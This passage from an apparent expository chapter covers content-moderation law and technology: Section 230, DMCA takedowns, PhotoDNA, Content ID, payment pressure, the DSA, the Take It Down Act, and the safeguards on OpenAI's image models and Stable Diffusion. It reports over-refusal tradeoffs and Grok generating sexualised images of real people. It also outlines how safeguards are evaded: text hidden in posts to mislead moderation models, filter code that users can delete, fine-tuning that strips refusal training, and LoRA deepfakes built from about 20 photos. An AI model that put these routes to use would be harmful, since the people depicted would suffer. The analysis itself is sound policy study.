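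*Zeran* therefore went further than undoing the Prodigy ruling by also removing the duty that the CompuServe decision had left in place. A host that knows about a libel can leave it up without being liable. One argument for this rule is that complaints are easy to send, and a host liable after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about, as the Rhode Island wholesaler did. But the rule gave Zeran no remedy against the only company able to stop the posts, and their author was anonymous. His case met Kraakman's first condition for gatekeeper liability, that direct penalties fail.

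Section 230 does not protect a service from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking cases. It also does not cover content the service helped create, so its application to AI output is disputed.

### Notice and takedown

Congress dealt with copyright separately, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). The act protects a host from damages for its users' infringement if the host meets several conditions. It must name an agent to receive complaints, remove material promptly once a copyright owner sends a proper notice, and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It does not have to search for infringing files.

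The uploader can contest the removal only after the material has come down, by sending a counter-notice that states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The host may then put the material back after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has sued. A host that ignores a valid notice can face damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement is wilful, whereas wrongly removing one user's video costs it almost nothing.

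The DMCA's drafters expected people to write to hosts, but software now sends most of the notices. Google Search processed 250,000 takedown requests in a year about fifteen years ago and more than five billion in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Many of the requests were for pages that Google had never listed, so the senders were evidently generating addresses without checking them.

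A false takedown notice can do damage when nobody examines it. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) recounts a case that the news site 404 Media uncovered. In October 2026 a company that fills YouTube with AI-generated videos used its automated takedown tool against Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of a reporter's email. This is only one case, but YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the requests sent through its public web form in 2025 were probably false claims of ownership.

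### Matching known files

A host receives a notice only after somebody has found the file, but hash matching lets it recognise a banned file as soon as a user uploads it. Ordinary hashes, or digital fingerprints, are unsuitable because changing one pixel changes the whole fingerprint. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid built PhotoDNA, which gives similar fingerprints to images that look alike.

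1. Trained analysts confirm that an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).
2. The software turns the image grey and shrinks it to a standard size, which discards differences of colour and resolution.
3. It divides the image into a grid and measures how sharply the brightness changes, and in which direction, within each part.
4. It stores those measurements as a list of 144 numbers, the hash. Nobody can look at the hash and see the picture.
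5. When a user uploads a file, the host computes its hash in the same way and compares it with the hashes on the list.
6. If the difference falls below a set threshold, the host treats the file as a copy, blocks it and reports it.

The comparison can be as simple as adding up squared differences:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{144} (a_i - b_i)^2$$

Suppose for simplicity that a hash has only three numbers, that the banned image's are 120, 40 and 200, and that two images match if the squared differences between their numbers add up to less than 100. A compressed copy with 118, 43 and 199 would match, because the total is 4 + 9 + 1 = 14. For an unrelated holiday photograph with 30, 180 and 90, the total would be 39,800. A higher threshold would catch copies that had been altered more heavily, but also more innocent pictures.

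PhotoDNA suited the problem because people kept uploading the same pictures. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) puts the number of CSAM images that historically circulated at several hundred thousand. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) shares the hashes among companies and received more than 20 million reports of such content in 2024. American law requires a host to report CSAM it knows about but not to look for it, so most of this checking is voluntary. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a similar body for terrorist material, held over 2.3 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items in early 2024. That is more than five hashes per item, probably because companies use different hashing methods and people edit the files.

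Hash lists include only images that an analyst has already seen. Until recently, someone had to abuse a child to produce a new image, which limited the number of new images. Generative AI removes that limit. In 2023, a single viral meme caused NCMEC's first day with a million reports, and NCMEC could cope because software grouped the copies together. The episode raised concerns, which Kelley and colleagues cite from earlier publications, that AI could produce a similar volume of images that were all different.

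Hosts can train a classifier to find new material, but the classifier has to judge what a picture shows. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Hash matching would have been very unlikely to make that error, since no analyst would have put his photograph on the list.

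### Content ID

YouTube applied the same idea to copyright in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. Record companies and film studios give YouTube reference copies of their works, and its Content ID system fingerprints these and compares them with users' uploads. When the system finds a match, it makes a claim on the video, and the owner's standing instructions determine whether YouTube blocks the video, tracks its audience or pays the owner the advertising revenue. The DMCA does not require YouTube to do any of this.

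TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest published counts.

| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Copyright owners who used it | 4,454 |
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | 67.42% |
| Claims that reached the last stage before a lawsuit | 10,698 |

Claims on YouTube rose 14% in a year and made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Copyright owners chose to take the revenue in more than 90% of cases. By December 2024 YouTube had paid them over $12 billion, which helps explain why they allowed uploads they could have blocked.

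YouTube can cite the 0.51% dispute rate as evidence that its system rarely errs, but the published figures don't show how many claims were wrong. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes. The number of errors could be higher, because someone who has lost a few cents of advertising revenue may not bother to dispute a claim. Some of those wins may also not have been errors, since a claim lapses if the owner doesn't respond within 30 days. The figures can't rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean 25 million mistakes.

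Many mistakes have little to do with the matching. A fingerprint can show that two recordings are the same, but not who owns them, whether the uploader has a licence or whether a clip counts as fair use. In its first copyright report, in 2021, YouTube warned that reference files with flawed ownership data could harm lawful expression, which it cites as a reason for restricting access to its matching system. As of 2025, it had approved only 7,626 copyright owners.

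YouTube has also begun checking for imitations of people instead of copies of files. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the site put claims about AI copies of a person's face in the same menu as Content ID claims. A successful claim blocks the video but puts no strike on the channel, and the person can't choose to share the revenue instead. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, Diab (2026) announced on 4 December 2026 that YouTube was starting to scan for AI imitations of singers' voices. The tool can catch a new song because it checks for the singer's voice instead of a particular recording. It covers only artists who sign up.

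### Pressure from payment companies

Section 230 protected hosts from most lawsuits, but hosts still needed someone to process payments. On 4 December 2020 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub, a pornography site that let anyone upload. Four days later the site restricted uploads to verified users. On 10 December Mastercard and Visa blocked the use of their cards on the site. Pornhub then took down every video from an unverified uploader. By the morning of 14 December the count on its search page had fallen from about 13.5 million videos to 4.7 million.

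That removed about 65% of the site in a few days. Victims had struggled for years to get single videos taken down. Nobody knows how many of the lost videos were unlawful. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces abuse images, had confirmed 118 cases on Pornhub from 2017 to 2019, but that count included only material it had seen. Pornhub sorted by uploader, as Kobo had in 2013, because it could not sort by what the videos showed. Unlike Kobo's authors, unverified uploaders had given the site no way to establish who was in a video or whether they had agreed.

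In April 2021 Mastercard turned the demand into general rules, which took effect that October. Banks that connect adult sites to its network must ensure the sites verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears, review material before publishing it, and resolve complaints about unlawful or non-consensual content within seven business days. The rules amount to prior vetting for a whole industry, adopted without a vote by any legislature. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, announced that it would ban explicit content and blamed its banks, but it reversed the decision within a week.

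The same pressure reached video games in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed many adult titles and adopted a rule against content that might break the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. On 24 July the smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult games, including lawful ones on other subjects, from search and browsing while it reviewed them. It later began to restore the free ones.

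Mastercard then stated that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that the processors had cited Mastercard's rule against transactions that could damage its goodwill. Both statements can be true, because a network writes a vague rule, a processor interprets it cautiously, and the shop interprets the processor's instructions more cautiously still. Developers whose games are removed then can't find anyone who admits to making the decision.

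PayPal backed down over text in 2012 after protests, and the payment companies partly backed down over games, but the new controls stayed on filmed pornography, where there can be a victim and a site can check identities. Sometimes a service closes when it loses a supplier. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* that MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, closed in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider.

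### Duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to nearly all hosts since February 2024. It keeps the older European rule that a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about but must act quickly once it does. Governments may not order a host to monitor everything. The Act also addresses the Prodigy problem, since a host does not lose its protection merely by looking for illegal content in good faith.

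The EU's Digital Services Act adds procedures that Section 230 lacks. Anyone can report illegal content of any kind. Hosts must tell uploaders why they removed something. All but small firms must also offer an internal appeal, after which the uploader can take the dispute to an independent body. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them, and pay for an outside audit each year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, against X in December 2025. The fine concerned misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it does not show how strictly the Commission will judge decisions about content.

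The US Take It Down Act covers only non-consensual intimate imagery, whether real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), this duty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $53,088.

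The deadline helps victims, who can't wait weeks while strangers copy a picture, but it leaves hosts little time to find out whether the person in it consented. Hosts also have a stronger financial incentive than booksellers did to remove doubtful material. If a post earns a host one dollar and keeping it up risks a penalty of $53,088, the host does better financially by removing it unless the chance of a penalty is below about 0.002%. The Act protects hosts that remove lawful images in good faith, and unlike the DMCA it gives the uploader no counter-notice. Someone who wants a lawful but embarrassing picture gone therefore has a reason to request its removal under the Act.

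Platforms must also remove known identical copies (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). Hash matching can find these copies but not a new fake of the same woman, so she has to find and report that one herself.

The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It also opened a website for complaints about platforms. The FTC (2026) suggests that platforms give every removal request a tracking number.

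The first enforcement step came a day after the duty began, when the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs. The letters carried no penalty, but they accused the companies of having no process for victims to request removal. Making the pictures was the larger harm, but the platform duty applies to what a service shows, not to what its software can produce.

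### AI on both sides of the host

Most hosts have treated AI-generated posts as ordinary posts. Gao and colleagues searched the public rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that 27 explicitly addressed AI-generated content. Of those, 25 extended existing bans to it, for example by adding AI to a rule against impersonation, and 18 required, encouraged or applied labels. Only five restricted AI content that broke no other rule. Platforms define AI-generated content differently. TikTok's definition covers any image, video or sound that machine learning has modified, while the Japanese art site Pixiv counts only work that AI mostly or wholly produced. The study did not test whether platforms enforced their rules.

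Seventeen of the 40 platforms offered their own AI tools, so those platforms may have helped make posts that they later have to judge.

Hosts also use AI to judge posts. Older classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples and had to be retrained when the policy changed. A language model can instead read the written policy along with the post. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. Two people independently judged 4,000 posts against Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then gave several models the same task.

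A random sample of 1,000 posts came closest to everyday use. The researchers considered 2.7% of them harmful. They scored each system on precision (the share of flagged posts that were harmful), recall (the share of harmful posts that it flagged) and F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
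|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 (Google) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (Google, open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

In a sample with 27 harmful posts, Gemini caught about 18 and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless ones. Bluesky's system, a mix of software and human moderators, missed nearly all the harmful posts but flagged no harmless ones. Its recall may be somewhat higher than the table suggests, because the paper also reports that it flagged 0.6% of the sample. If that means six correct flags out of 27, its recall would be 22%. All the recall figures are rough because there were so few harmful posts. Bluesky may also prefer missing a rude post to removing a harmless one, which F1 does not take into account.

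When the researchers gave the models specific instructions on what counts and what is exempt, the models flagged about half as many posts and came closer to the human judgments. Llama Guard, a Meta model built specifically to detect unsafe content, did much worse than the general model it was built on (0.14 against 0.44), even when given the full policy. The models also applied the policy selectively. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, Gemma never cited half of the 177 rules, and it tended to label some posts rude that another model, Qwen, labelled acceptable.

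*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on this method alone. A written policy is only one of the instructions a model receives, and the developer's instructions rank above it. Users can hide text in a post that misleads the model. Volunteer moderators who stop deciding cases lose the knowledge their rules came from, and a model can't be held accountable for a wrong decision. The paper recommends that models assist human moderators but not replace them. It reports no experiment, but the Bluesky results support at least part of its argument, since nearly half of the posts that the best model flagged were harmless.

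About 85 people could check every post that Gemini would flag on Bluesky, at 20 seconds each. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, or about 3.7 million a day, and Gemini's error rates would produce some 123,000 flags a day. The reviewers would clear roughly 55,000 harmless posts a day but would never see the 33,000 or so harmful ones that the model had missed.

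## Hosted AI models, 2022–2026

Moderators at a social network judge posts that people have already written, but since 2022, companies that run generative AI models have been able to step in before the content exists. The image generators DALL·E 2, from OpenAI, and Midjourney opened to the public that year, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November. All three are hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, so customers have to send their requests to the provider.

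The provider of a hosted model can examine any request on any subject, and it can change its checks for every customer overnight. No earlier gatekeeper was in this position. Licensers read finished manuscripts, and a copier that rejects banknotes detects only a known mark. Deployers build their own apps on a hosted model, but their customers' requests still pass through the provider's computers. A provider can still check carelessly, as when xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people on request in the winter of 2025–26.

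Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a woman and another of her colleague, and asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of the two kissing at an office party. He may be the colleague, making a joke invitation to the couple's wedding, or a former boyfriend who plans to send the picture to her employer.

### Filters, rules and refusals

The first safeguard is applied to the training data, long before the man opens the app. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on an image model released that September, describes classifiers that reduce explicit material in that data, including sexual content involving minors. A model that has learned from few such pictures should be worse at drawing them. The filter can't help with the office party, because any useful image model has to learn what kisses, offices and faces look like.

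OpenAI's written rules for customers, *Usage policies* (2026), ban non-consensual intimate content, CSAM (whether or not AI made it), and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The wedding invitation complies with the last rule and the former boyfriend's picture breaks it, even though the two pictures could be identical.

A second document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants the model itself to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which the company reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their apps within them, and users direct the model within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around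 Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. He also contrasted the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which puts more weight on character.

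Under the Spec, minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, which in the office party case depend on which man is asking.

Companies also write such rules to protect themselves. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protection from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. Companies can also change the rules quickly. OpenAI tried to block every picture of a public figure in its DALL·E models, but in March 2025 it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Six months later, it launched its video generator Sora 2 without letting users request public figures by text (*Sora 2 System Card*, 2025).

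A written rule has no effect until training or software applies it, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In refusal training, developers show a model forbidden requests paired with the replies they want, then reinforce similar replies. The model learns to decline such requests, but it can fail to do so when a request looks unlike the examples. ChatGPT's chat model receives the man's request first and can decline to start the image generator. It could ask whether the couple agreed, but it could not verify his answer.

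OpenAI has also trained some models to answer a forbidden request by fulfilling a safer version of it. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 compares a standard mode with a "thinking" mode, which uses a model trained this way, on prompts the company designed to produce forbidden pictures. The standard mode drew a forbidden picture 22.0% of the time and thinking mode 6.7%. Thinking mode also reasons at length and searches the web, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

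### Checking the request and the picture

If the chat model passes the request on, separate programs take over. In ChatGPT Images 2.5 they work in this order:

1. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before the image generator receives anything.
2. A second model, trained to reason about the policies, checks the text together with any uploaded photographs.
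3. The generator draws the picture.
4. The second model checks the finished picture and can block it before the man sees it.

The last check matters because harmless words can produce a harmful picture. A misleading description can't get around this check, because it examines the picture itself.

Many classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the score at which to block content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier for deployers that gives a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. As with PhotoDNA's threshold, a setting that catches more harmful content also leads to more false positives.

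Uploaded photographs get extra child-safety checks. OpenAI uses hash matching to find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to find new material. Outsiders know little about how well such classifiers work. Tech Policy Press counted fewer than five commercial classifiers that detect new CSAM and argued that their makers have little incentive to publish performance figures.

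OpenAI published figures for a classifier that estimates whether a realistic photograph shows a child. It tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 realistic pictures of children. The classifier recognised 97% of those and missed about 33. A fifth of the images it labelled as children, or about 270, were something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, and at launch the generator refused to edit any realistic photograph of a child. It could therefore refuse to edit a 25-year-old's own picture if she looked 17.

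Age is at least partly visible in a photograph, but consent isn't. The two possible men in the example send the same words and photographs, so even a perfect classifier would have to treat them alike. The company can refuse all such edits, including the wedding invitation, or allow them all and help the former boyfriend. The software also can't establish that the man owns the photographs or has given his real name.

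At launch, OpenAI's Sora 2 checked for consent outside the user's request. It blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control the use of their own likeness. This resembles Mastercard's requirement that adult sites verify everyone who appears in a video. Refusing by default protects even people who have never heard of Sora. It also inconveniences people with harmless reasons, since both members of a couple would have to sign up before either could make an invitation showing them together.

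OpenAI acknowledged that some misuse of Sora depends on context that its classifiers don't have. A user who downloads a realistic clip of a flooded street may then use it as a scene in a film or as a false report of a disaster.

### Marks that get lost

If the man receives his picture, it carries a provenance mark, which is metadata or a hidden signal showing that AI made it. OpenAI uses a metadata format called Content Credentials, overseen by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software writes a digitally signed statement into the file, naming the tool that made the picture. Altering the statement breaks the signature, but software that copies or compresses the file can drop the statement altogether.

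ChatGPT images also carry SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind. The watermark is in the image itself, so it remains when a website deletes the metadata. Someone still has to run the detector, and neither the watermark nor the metadata identifies the man or shows whether the couple agreed.

Content Credentials were supposed to let social networks warn users about AI-generated content. In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it contained the credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed them, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The result suggests that removal was routine, though a single video can't give a reliable failure rate.

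Larger tests measured the labels that viewers see. Over three weeks in 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. In 2026 it posted more than 200 new images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105, or 14%.

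Four of the five platforms had improved since the first test. But these were easy cases, because the images came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and the tester wasn't trying to hide anything. Some failures began with the generator, since Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its own meta.ai. Others came from ordinary file handling. Indicator found that saving a video to a laptop before posting it elsewhere was enough to remove the metadata.

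Asking a chatbot whether a video is AI-generated is a poor substitute for a mark on the video. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the fake videos made with Sora in a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

A lost mark also matters to the woman in the example because, if her employer receives the picture, she may not know which company's tool made it, and so may not know where to complain.

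### Accounts and reports

Unlike a copier maker, the provider can link requests to an account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated detection, user reports and human review. The company can warn customers, restrict what they share or close their accounts, and customers can appeal by email. Reviewing an account can reveal patterns that a single request doesn't show. One request for a picture of two colleagues kissing means little, but an account that requests similar pictures of thirty different women in a week is much more suspicious.

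Some findings go to the authorities. OpenAI reports apparent CSAM to NCMEC, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. The figure includes material that users uploaded, so it isn't a count of AI-generated images. OpenAI also says it may send several reports about the same user or file.

Account review can't show what the man does with the picture after he downloads it. If he emails it, OpenAI will learn of the harm only through a complaint. Sora's own app, by contrast, had a public feed, so OpenAI was also a host there and could remove a reported video. At every stage, some people try to get past the controls, and some succeed.

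### Ten million requests

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when few requests are harmful. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 9,500 harmful requests and misses 500. It also blocks 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct.

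The general formula is

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

where *p* is the share of requests that break the rules, *s* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of lawful requests that it wrongly blocks. When *p* is tiny, *f* has to be tiny as well.

| Lawful requests wrongly blocked | Number blocked | Share of all blocks that are correct |
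|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,900 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 90% |

Deezer's detector, with its narrower task, has an error rate like the one in the bottom row.

Stricter settings quickly block many more lawful requests. Suppose the provider raises the catch rate from 95% to 99%, and the share of lawful requests wrongly blocked doubles to 2%. It stops 400 more harmful requests and blocks another 99,900 lawful ones, about 250 for each harmful request. That tradeoff may be acceptable to stop CSAM, but hardly anyone would accept it to stop a rude cartoon.

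A wrong refusal often does less harm than a wrong takedown, because the customer may be able to reword the request and get the image a minute later. But rewording won't help a novelist whose whole subject sets off the classifier.

The provider can easily estimate its wrong blocks, because a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests would contain about 913 lawful ones. Misses are much harder to count because the 500 missed requests are among nearly 9.9 million that the classifier allowed. A reviewer would have to read almost 20,000 allowed requests, on average, to find one. Developers therefore have a practical reason to measure misses with prompts written to break the rules.

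### Published error rates

OpenAI has published several such tests. The next table gives the share of rule-breaking results that got past all the safeguards and the share of permitted requests that the safeguards refused or blocked.

| System and test | Got through | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o images, March 2025: prompts from outside testers | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o images: prompts that software generated | 2.5% | 17.0% |
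| GPT-4o images: prompts modelled on real use | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Sora 2, September 2025: testers' prompts in six categories | 0.3–4.9% | 0.9–5.4% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026: prompts meant to break the rules | 0.9% | not published |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026: prompts meant to break the rules | 1.1% | not published |

In OpenAI's tests, training GPT-4o to refuse requests reduced the share of results that broke the rules but also blocked more permitted requests. OpenAI asked outside testers to try to defeat the system and turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. With only the classifiers working, 4.5% of the results broke the rules and the system refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, 2.9% of the results broke the rules and the system refused 14.4% of permitted requests. The testers had written prompts close to the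 boundary between permitted and prohibited requests, where a cautious model makes most of its mistakes. On prompts modelled on real use, the chat model's refusals changed each figure by only 0.3 percentage points.

For Sora 2, OpenAI generated videos with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests, then tested whether its classifiers would block them. The classifiers missed 0.3% of the videos about self-harm and wrongly blocked 5.4% of the harmless ones in that category. For extremism and hate, they missed 3.2% and wrongly blocked 0.9%. These rates are consistent with OpenAI choosing to block more harmless videos in order to let through fewer that encourage suicide.

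The 0.9% for Images 2.0 seems better than Sora's results partly because it is a share of all 3,112 prompts OpenAI ran, and most of the resulting pictures were harmless. OpenAI's grader, an AI model that combined ten separate judgments into each verdict, found that 685 pictures broke the rules. The check on the finished picture would have caught 598 of these, and the check on the request 529. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27, or 3.9% of the rule-breaking pictures, which is within Sora's range.

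If the two checks had made independent mistakes, about 20 pictures would have got past both, instead of 27. The checks evidently tended to miss the same pictures, so a second check adds less protection than its own catch rate implies.

The measured failure rate depends on the test as well as the model. In September, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 on a new set of prompts, and 1.64% of them produced a rule-breaking picture, nearly twice the April figure. Images 2.5 had a lower rate on the same prompts, 1.09%, but the difference was not statistically significant. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%. If the test used 193 prompts, the smallest number that fits those percentages, one bad picture got through instead of four. The 0% that OpenAI reported for extremism fits a test of only 39 prompts. A system that failed 5% of the time would have about a one-in-seven chance of passing all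 39.

OpenAI wrote the rules and the prompts, built the safeguards and ran the grader. A harmful picture that neither the safeguards nor the grader recognised would count as safe. The company warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that real customers rarely send prompts like these. It has since released Images 2.6.

The missing figures in the right-hand column are a bigger problem. A generator that refused every request would let nothing harmful through, so a safety rate means little without a false-refusal rate. OpenAI published both rates in 2025 but only the safety rate in the two 2026 reports.

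Even the 2025 false-refusal rates leave out many refusals of lawful requests, because OpenAI counted a refusal as wrong only if the request complied with the company's own policies. In March 2025, those policies made the generator refuse to imitate a living artist's style, which copyright law generally allows. The test would have counted those refusals as correct.

In *OR-Bench* (2025), outside researchers Cui, Chiang and colleagues studied refusals in chatbots. They used language models to write 80,000 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, as when a programmer asks how to "kill" a process. Across the 32 models they tested, those that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones. The rank correlation was close to 0.9, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Other language models decided which prompts were harmless, so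 a few probably weren't. The prompts were also meant to be tricky, and refusal rates in everyday use would be much lower.

### False news claims

Someone who asks a chatbot an innocent question can get a false answer. In August 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on ten false claims then in the news. It put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of the 300 answers, up from 18% a year earlier.

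Over the same year, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. In 2024 they gave false answers to 18% of all questions, which was 26% of the 69% they answered. At that error rate, answering every question would have raised the share of false answers from 18% to 26%. So roughly half the rise in false answers came from answering more questions and the other half from answering less accurately, unless the questions they used to decline were the hardest ones. The share of responses that corrected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

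NewsGuard's test covered only ten claims, a third of its prompts were written as if by a propagandist, and companies have since replaced the models. NewsGuard also sells its lists of false claims to AI companies, which gives it an interest in showing that chatbots need them. Its figures still show that both answering and declining carry risks. Chatbots often have to judge a claim within hours of its first appearance, and those that declined to answer also withheld correct information from people who asked in good faith.

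## Open-weight models and the apps built on them, 2022–2026

Every safeguard in ChatGPT relies on requests passing through OpenAI's computers. In August 2022 the British company Stability AI gave up that kind of control when it released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion, roughly a billion numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a good graphics card could then run the model at home. Artists and researchers valued that freedom because no company could decide which images they were allowed to make.

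The former boyfriend who wants a fake picture of a woman kissing her colleague could use this model without opening an account. Stability would never receive his request, so it could not refuse, notice that he had made thirty similar pictures, or report him. If it later improved its safeguards, it could publish a new version but could not make him install it.

### What survives a download

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that compared each finished picture with a short list of mostly sexual concepts and replaced close matches with a black image. The program also hid a watermark in the picture. Both were separate steps in the code, and users could remove them by editing a few lines.

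Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, such as a chatbot's refusal training. Nobody can delete these by editing the code, but further training can undo them. Further training can also teach a model something new, such as one woman's face. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* unchanged, trains two much smaller ones, *A* and *B*, and adds their product:

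$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 1,000, together they hold 32,000, or 3.2% as many. The training therefore needs little memory and few examples, and it produces a small file that people can share. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes online tutorials that explain how to make a LoRA of a person from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes. This requires a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which only the most expensive home cards had at the time, but people can rent one by the hour.

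Users can also add several LoRAs to a model at once. One file may let it generate a woman's face, while another lets it generate nudity and comes from a stranger. A site that inspected the first file would find only ordinary portraits.

Filtering the training data has a longer-lasting effect. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability used a classifier to estimate the probability that each training picture was unsafe, and dropped every picture that scored above 0.1. This also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew people badly. Two weeks later Stability released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a cut-off of 0.98, dropping only pictures that the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. Many users blamed filtering again when Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew mangled bodies in 2024, though other faults in the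 training could have caused this.

Someone who downloads a model trained on filtered data can still train it on the excluded material, but they have to find suitable pictures and use more computing time. They can also use an older version. Around the start of 2025, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5, released before the strict filter, from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Old banknote designs weakened newer security features in the same way.

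Errors in the training data also persist. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found links to more than 1,000 confirmed CSAM images in LAION-5B, the public list of web pictures from which Stability had drawn its training data. Its makers withdrew the list and published a cleaned version the following August, but nobody could recall the models people had already downloaded.

### Downloadable models of real people

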